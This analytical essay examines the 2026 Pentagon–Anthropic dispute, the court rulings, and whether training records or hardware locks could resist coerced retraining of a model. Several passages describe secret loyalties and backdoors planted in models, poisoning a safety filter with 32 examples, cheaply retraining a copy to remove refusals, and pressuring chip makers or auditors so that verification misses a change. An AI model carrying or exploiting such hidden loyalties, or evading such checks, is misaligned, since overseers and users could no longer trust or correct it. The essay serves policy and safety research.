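The San Francisco court's account of these events describes no order to retrain Claude. The Pentagon demanded different contract terms and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its services on those terms. Hegseth's public statement called for "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models, which could also cover refusals that Claude had learned in training, but nobody gave an instruction to change the weights on that basis.

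### The government's case

The government's argument starts from the widely shared principle that elected leaders and their appointees answer to the public for military decisions, and a software supplier doesn't. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. Amodei publicly agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether refusing to supply a product for two particular uses is a veto or an ordinary condition of sale.

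According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that officials who wanted an exception to one of the limits would have to call the company in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably object to waiting for a supplier's permission during an operation, which helps to explain the Pentagon's view. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

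The other argument was about reliability. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its limits. He described the model as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. A restriction hidden in billions of weights is harder for a buyer to find and object to than a term in a contract.

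### Access to the deployed model

The claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation turned out to be wrong. According to evidence that the government didn't rebut, once Anthropic delivers the model, it can't view the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before anyone used it.

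The government then dropped this argument, telling the San Francisco court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Its remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and political judgements.

The court wasn't persuaded. The Pentagon already tested each new model with prompts that resembled its intended uses, and it controlled when a new model went into service. The Pentagon offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Many other suppliers could also hide unwanted functions in an update. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company, and the court concluded that this distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism.

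The technical worry deserves more credit than it received, because a buyer that tested only realistic tasks could easily miss a backdoor like the ones Souly and colleagues planted. The Pentagon had a finished model and couldn't see how the supplier had trained it, a problem that much of the research on verifying training runs is meant to solve. But the possibility of a hidden change isn't evidence that a particular company plans to make one, and the government identified no evidence that Anthropic did.

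### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the designations rested on different laws. It challenged the first designation in the San Francisco court, which temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. Challenges under the second law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's control over vital technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

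On August 27, the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law aimed at covert sabotage to an open disagreement about contract terms. Michael's memorandum was the government's entire risk analysis, and he wrote it after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban.

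The court also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, since it implied that Claude was essential to national security, not a danger to it. This is a good point but not conclusive, since a buyer can badly want a product and still distrust its maker. Michael's friendly email about a new contract was more awkward for the government, because he sent it two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat.

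On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

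The San Francisco court had given less weight to what appear to be some of the same events. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The disagreement over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with another supplier, questioned Claude's use. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

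| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal technology purchases |
| Who might create the risk, in the law's words | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
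| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference. The law in the Washington case covers a risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, so it is easier to apply to a supplier that openly restricts its own model. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. But the wording can't explain the courts' disagreement about free speech, where they drew opposite conclusions about why the government had acted.

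Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but reject the broader ban on business with other agencies and military contractors. Even the San Francisco court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

In the Washington ruling, the majority counted the refusals Anthropic had trained into its models as part of the security risk, even though the company had disclosed them. Nobody ordered Anthropic to remove them. A developer that trains its models to refuse certain requests could therefore lose military business because of that training, even if no official asks it to retrain them.

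Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Her two colleagues had suggested that the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker might be enough to justify those actions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

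CCIA, a technology trade association whose members sell to the government, also objected. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

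### Could the government order retraining?

No court has had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to retrain a model. Rozenshtein (2026) examined the question in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published the day after Hegseth made his threat. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but in the article he found real strengths in the government's position.

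The Act dates from the Korean War. Its main section gives the president two kinds of power. The first is to require companies to fill government orders before others, which agencies do regularly. Applied to Claude, this would give the Pentagon earlier access to the same product everyone else gets. The second is to make companies accept contracts and to allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Presidents used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have rarely reviewed it.

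Rozenshtein's answer depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product on new terms or for a new product. Some federal agencies think the Act can make a company supply things it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly and didn't. The regulations also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

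#### Changed terms

The Pentagon's actual demand was closer to a change of contract terms than to retraining. The government could argue that Claude without the two contractual limits is the same product, because its weights and abilities are unchanged. The president has very broad power to set conditions, and Rozenshtein thinks the language granting it arguably favours the government.

Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer anyone Claude without them. This argument seems weaker after the San Francisco ruling, which established that the limits had no technical effect on the model. If removing them leaves the model file unchanged, a judge might be reluctant to treat the result as a new product.

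#### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a model with different weights and behaviour looks much more like a new product. The government could still argue that retraining is a development service, since the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

Anthropic could respond with the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find sweeping new powers in vague laws. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would help Anthropic less than it helps some companies, because Congress plainly intended the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy. Rozenshtein argues that the government's case weakens as its demand moves further from priority access to an existing product.

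An order to retrain a model would also raise a free-speech question. If a company's decisions about what its model will refuse are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to remove those refusals might force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't settle the question because it concerned whom the Pentagon buys from, and refusing to buy a product is much less intrusive than ordering its maker to rebuild it.

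#### The FBI's requests to Apple

The closest American comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. As in a demand to retrain a model, the government wanted engineers to weaken a protection their company had built. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

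The comparison only partly helps Anthropic. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in their procedures but includes no general power to make companies produce things. The Defense Production Act does include that power, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might resist forcing a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

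#### Pressure without a ruling

A company might have to obey before a court ruled. The Act carries criminal penalties, so the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. A judge can sometimes do that within days, but retraining a model to remove some refusals might take no longer. If the judge took a week, the company might already have handed over the altered model.

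The threat can also work without an order, because Hegseth needed only to make it credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Rozenshtein notes that other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic held out, but a smaller developer might have given in under the same pressure. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

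Rozenshtein would prefer that Congress write rules for military AI, which would leave less for a supplier and a cabinet secretary to fight over. When he wrote, Congress had extended the Defense Production Act only through September 2026, so any later order under it would need another extension.

### A British order to Apple

Britain has a law designed for this kind of demand. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, to issue a notice requiring a communications company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. The company generally may not reveal that it has received the notice.

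In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the UK government had secretly served a notice on Apple the month before. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's stored data only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read that data or hand over readable copies. The notice reportedly covered users anywhere in the world.

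Apple didn't build a way in. Later that month, it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It also brought a legal challenge, and in April 2025 a tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users.

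The secrecy is the biggest difference from Anthropic's case. Anthropic could argue in public, attract allies and point to officials' posts in court, while the public learned of the British notice only through a leak. Apple couldn't read the data, but the law allowed the government to demand that it become able to. Apple kept its promise not to build a back door, but British users still lost the protection.

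## Whether binding would withstand such a demand

Apparently, no published design is meant to help a developer resist an order to retrain its model. The closest idea is the binding commitment from Petrie and colleagues, a rule that owners choose for their own AI chips and can't remove for a fixed period. It is one of several rough sketches, and Petrie and colleagues aren't confident that all of them are practical. Other researchers want to stop people from secretly training a model to serve them, but they rely mostly on audits and access controls. Testing the published guarantees against a coerced retraining therefore means applying them to a problem they weren't designed to solve.

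### When the checker applies the pressure

Most of this literature assumes that the developer might cheat and that a state, regulator or auditor does the checking. When a developer is coerced into retraining a model, the state that would normally do the checking may be the one making the demand.

Rozenshtein points out that the Biden administration used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their training, safety tests and weights. In 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

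The standard guarantees of a proof don't help much with this. Soundness protects an honest verifier from a lying developer, and zero knowledge protects an honest developer's secrets from a curious verifier, but neither protects an honest developer from a verifier that can fine it or take away its customers.

A developer that gives in to a secret demand has to hide the retraining, which makes it the dishonest trainer that most of these designs were built to catch. Soundness becomes useful again, because the developer can't produce a valid proof that the altered weights came from the original run. But the state that made the demand may be able to pressure the chip maker, the auditor and the staff, and each published design depends on at least one of these staying honest.

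The number of people who can run the check also matters. Liu and Sharma intend their record to be public, so that any verifier with the starting weights can examine it. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor installs the network tap, holds the secret seed and issues the challenges. A state that ran this audit and wanted the model altered could choose not to issue any challenges.

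### Five demands

A developer could publish a commitment, a valid record of the whole training run (including the safety stage) and a hash of the final weights, though nobody has yet done all of this for a leading model. The table shows what would happen if the developer had only these records, and what would happen if it also had a lock, meaning a binding commitment that keeps the weights on approved chips and stops those chips from retraining them. The table assumes that each mechanism works as its designers describe.

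| Demand | With records only | With a lock as well |
|---|---|---|
| Secret order to alter the model | Exposed if the public gets the altered model and outsiders can check it; missed if only the government gets it | Blocked until the lock expires |
| Open legal order | Already public | Blocked until the lock expires |
| Executive or insider acting alone | Exposed if someone else checks the model in use | Blocked, unless the insider can get the necessary approvals |
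| Pressure on the chip maker, verifier or key holders | May be missed | May not be blocked, and the change may look authorised |
| Order to train a new model elsewhere | Missed, unless the developer releases the model | Not blocked |

#### A secret order

A government might order the developer to remove some refusals from its public model and forbid it to tell anyone. Outsiders could use the published hash to detect the change only if they could check which model was answering them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the model in service with a reference hash, ideally through special hardware, but this would not inform the public if only the company saw the result.

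The developer might stop publishing proofs. That would look suspicious, but chip errors and outages can interrupt proofs too, so outsiders couldn't be sure of the reason.

If the government wants the altered model only for its own use, public checks won't detect it, but Petrie and colleagues describe one mechanism that could help. Their proposed chips would log where they send data, which would let a developer prove that a model's weights had gone only to a particular set of chips. Giving a copy to a government agency would make that claim false. The proof would work only if every chip that had ever held the weights kept these logs.

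They also describe "compute accounting", in which a developer shows that its declared jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. A secret retraining would leave a gap in the accounts, but the gap might be very small. In a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, accounts accurate to within 0.1% would leave about 16 GPUs unexplained, which could be enough for a short retraining job.

#### An open legal order

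If a court or minister openly orders the retraining, detecting it adds little, because the developer can do the work in public and add the new steps to its record, and every proof will be valid. The record could still show whether the developer stayed within the order, for instance by training only on the data it had declared.

A lock would delay compliance until it expired. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Part III of the flexHEG reports, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that locking only some data centres would achieve much against AI developers or states willing to break agreed safety rules openly, because the violators could move the work to other chips. A government that makes its demand in public could do the same if it has its own computers and can get hold of the weights.

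#### An executive or insider acting alone

The published designs do best in this case, because one person usually can't change the law or order a chip maker to cooperate. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of concentrated power without accountability. Junior researchers also pose a risk, since they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention.

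For example, a chief executive might ask one engineer to retrain the model overnight and deploy it. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve any new model, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed weights match the approved ones. The overnight version would fail that check. A lock that required several approvals would prevent the training from starting.

Both protections depend on colleagues who can refuse the chief executive. Neither would catch an insider who added harmful examples to the dataset before the company committed to it, or one who retrained a copy of the weights elsewhere and used it privately.

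#### Pressure on the chip maker, verifier or key holders

A state could also approach the firms and people that the checks rely on. A cooperating chip maker could make a false attestation look genuine, so anyone relying on attested hardware alone would miss the change.

Aarne and Petrie take this risk seriously, and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. For their proposed chips, they suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. By the same formula, the chance falls to 0.8% for eight altered chips, which is enough to fill one server. Random testing is therefore much more likely to find a widespread backdoor than a few altered chips, and a few may be all that a retraining job needs.

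A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the chip maker in the same way, but the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues depends heavily on an honest auditor.

If enough key holders sign under pressure, the lock opens and the retraining is recorded as a properly approved change. The log would show who signed, but not that someone had threatened them.

#### A new model outside the system

A commitment covers one model. If a government orders the developer to train another on ordinary computers, the binding doesn't apply to the new model, and the first model's record remains valid.

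Aarne and Petrie point out that a company can't release a secretly trained model without revealing that an unverified training run took place. Customers could ask for the new model's record and find that it had none. This check doesn't help if the model never leaves a government network. Aarne and Petrie also think companies are less likely to spend huge sums on a model they can't release, but a government could pay for one, and would need much less money if it could start from a copy of the existing weights.

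### Retraining a copy

Published estimates put the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B at $60 million to $120 million, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nobody seems to have published a current price for retraining a model of this size to drop some of its refusals, but a standard rule of thumb gives a rough figure:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

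If the job used 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, it would involve 20 million tokens and about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The table assumes that the original run cost $100 million and that each operation costs the same in a small job as in a large one.

| Job, for a model with 405 billion weights | Training tokens | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 15.6 trillion | $100 million |
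| Fine-tuning as extensive as K2-Horizon's | 330 billion | $2.1 million |
| Narrow retraining on 10,000 examples | 20 million | $130 |

The narrow job would cost more than estimated, because small jobs use chips less efficiently and people have to prepare the data and test the result. Even at 100 times the estimate, it would cost only $13,000, which won't deter a government or a large company that already has the weights.

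A lock therefore protects a model only if no usable copy exists outside it, which a developer would find very hard to prove. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain dangerous AI, explains that ordinary training creates many copies of a model on many chips. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by physically attacking the hardware, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Nobody has yet found a way to prove that a developer has deleted a model's weights, so even an honest developer might be unable to convince others that it kept no spare copy.

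*The Closing Window* concludes that once a developer has created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor how the developer runs it and watch for leaks. That may be sensible for dangerous models, but a developer trying to resist its own government would then be monitored by that government.

### The argument that the developer can't comply

A developer might hope that a lock on its weights would work like the time locks some shops fit to their safes. The staff can't open the safe, so threatening them achieves nothing, and a sign saying so may deter robbers who believe it. Apple was in a similar position with Advanced Data Protection, because it couldn't hand over data that it couldn't read.

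The argument has some legal force. American courts generally don't punish people for failing to do the impossible, but they are much less forgiving when someone made compliance impossible to avoid an order. A developer that locked its weights for security reasons long before any dispute would therefore be in a stronger position than one that locked them after receiving a demand.

However, a developer bound by a lock still has its engineers, data and expertise. When Apple had no tool for unlocking iPhones, the FBI tried to make it write one. Similarly, even if a court accepted that a developer can't alter one set of weights, it could order the developer to train another. It could also order the developer not to renew the lock, or order any approvers within its jurisdiction to sign.

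Governments can also forbid such locks in advance. British law already lets a minister require a company to keep the ability to remove its encryption. A government that buys AI can get much the same result through its contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Another clause could just as easily exclude models that the supplier can't change.

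A government can also punish the company without touching the weights. On the day he banned Anthropic's products, Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it did not help during the phase-out. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

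A government may take a model out of use. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* discusses a 2026 order by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 for all foreign nationals at once, without tying the action to a specific prohibited use. A lock does not protect against a government that is willing to go without the model or to make others go without it.

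Most of these responses take time, though, and many are public. Without a lock, the developer might have to hand over an altered model before a judge could suspend the order, but probably not if the lock had a month left to run.

A delay could also weaken threats that never become formal orders, because managers who are frightened into agreeing within an afternoon still can't open a lock that has three weeks left to run. Saying that a developer can't comply therefore means only that it can't comply quickly using the locked copy. This could be valuable in a dispute that a court will settle soon, but it won't stop a government that is prepared to wait.

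### Hidden loyalties

Perhaps the best reason to want binding is that someone could secretly make a widely used model serve them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, which someone has deliberately given to a model without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. The actor could be a state, a company or an AI executive.

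So far, the evidence comes mainly from small experiments. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular actor under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models and observe their behaviour couldn't reliably tell them from normal ones. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* concludes that people can already train loyalties like these into open-weight models. It's still unclear whether current methods could produce a model that uses its own judgement to secretly serve someone in all kinds of situations.

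In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins. The behavior shows what a model's loyalty might look like in practice, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted such a loyalty.

Binding would make it harder to secretly add a loyalty after the recorded run. It would do much less about a loyalty that entered during the run, just as it does little about poisoned data. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker could split the data between pretraining and later stages so that each part looks harmless. A lock could then make matters worse by making the hidden loyalty harder to remove.

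The proposals mostly concern who can access the training process and what auditors can see. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* asks developers not to automatically trust anyone, including executives, with access to the training pipeline. It also warns that an attacker with this access could compromise the monitoring software, and cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that auditors examine models, training data and training code. It also proposes rules, including in government contracts, that stop AI systems from helping with a coup.

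These measures would help against a rogue insider and might help against a secret government order. They don't address an open order, because a loyalty that the law requires and everyone knows about isn't secret. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* uses an even narrower definition, a loyalty hidden from legitimate actors "including the AI developer", which seems to exclude a change that the developer knowingly makes under pressure.

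### Who gets to fix the rules

The most practical objection to a lock is the amendment problem. A lock that stops a government also stops the developer's engineers from fixing a dangerous flaw.

The other main objection concerns democratic control. When Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic, he said that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His conclusions about Anthropic were questionable, but the principle is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to a lock than to a contract. Anthropic's limits were open to negotiation, and the company dropped most of them when the Pentagon asked. Nobody can renegotiate a lock before it expires, and until then it binds the company's later managers, its customers and any newly elected government, none of whom agreed to it.

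*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that encryption can help companies place their handling of data outside existing rules, and that work on AI safety can shift regulators' attention from legal requirements to voluntary standards, leaving companies with more freedom. By this reasoning, a developer that says it can't comply may just have found another way to avoid regulation. That would be a fair criticism of a company that locked in its own preferences and called the result safety, but it's less convincing if the lock preserves a safeguard that the law requires or if the demand itself is illegal.

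Locks could also support democratic control. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's military consisted largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would effectively control the country. Strong hardware guarantees could then help keep the armed forces under the control of elected civilians. A general who wanted to retrain the systems before a coup would first have to get past the lock. But this argument supports locks whose rules public institutions set, and it gives a private company no special right to set them.

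Petrie and colleagues warn that anyone who can set the rules on such chips gains a great deal of power at very little cost, whereas chips that only verify would give states no new power to coerce.

For similar reasons, exposing a change is easier to defend than blocking one. If outsiders discover a secret retraining, courts and voters can still decide whether it was justified, and the developer can still repair its model. A lock delays good changes as well as bad ones. However, exposure may come only after the retrained model has caused harm.

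A law could settle some of these disputes. The Atlantic Council article calls for a statute that defines what the government may demand of AI developers. Such a statute would give developers and officials clearer limits than a lock could, and a legislature could change it later. But it would protect a developer only as long as the government obeyed it and the courts could enforce it in time.

### What a buyer would want to know

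Governments also buy AI, and a buyer has reasons to want its supplier bound. The Pentagon feared that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concession helped Anthropic, but it also means that the Pentagon has the same problem with every supplier.

Vetting the company doesn't remove the worry about what it might have trained into its models. The Pentagon still had this worry about Anthropic after giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, a process that took 18 months.

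A buyer could use a verified training record to see which data the developer declared, whether the developer followed the declared process and whether that process produced the delivered model. The record wouldn't prove that the model had no hidden limits. Petrie and colleagues think it may be possible to verify that a developer trained a model in a particular way to follow a published set of principles. They consider this an open problem, partly because a model may not have precisely defined goals.

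Buyers would therefore still need to test the models themselves. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy from several developers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier. Banerjee and Aarne add that government staff could use one company's model to check another's work.

Some developers may not want to give buyers such a detailed record, because it could document the training behind every refusal, and the Washington ruling treated even disclosed refusals as part of the security risk. But a good record would make it much harder for a supplier to alter a future model unnoticed, which was the government's remaining worry in the San Francisco case. It would also make it harder for the Pentagon to have a public model altered in secret.
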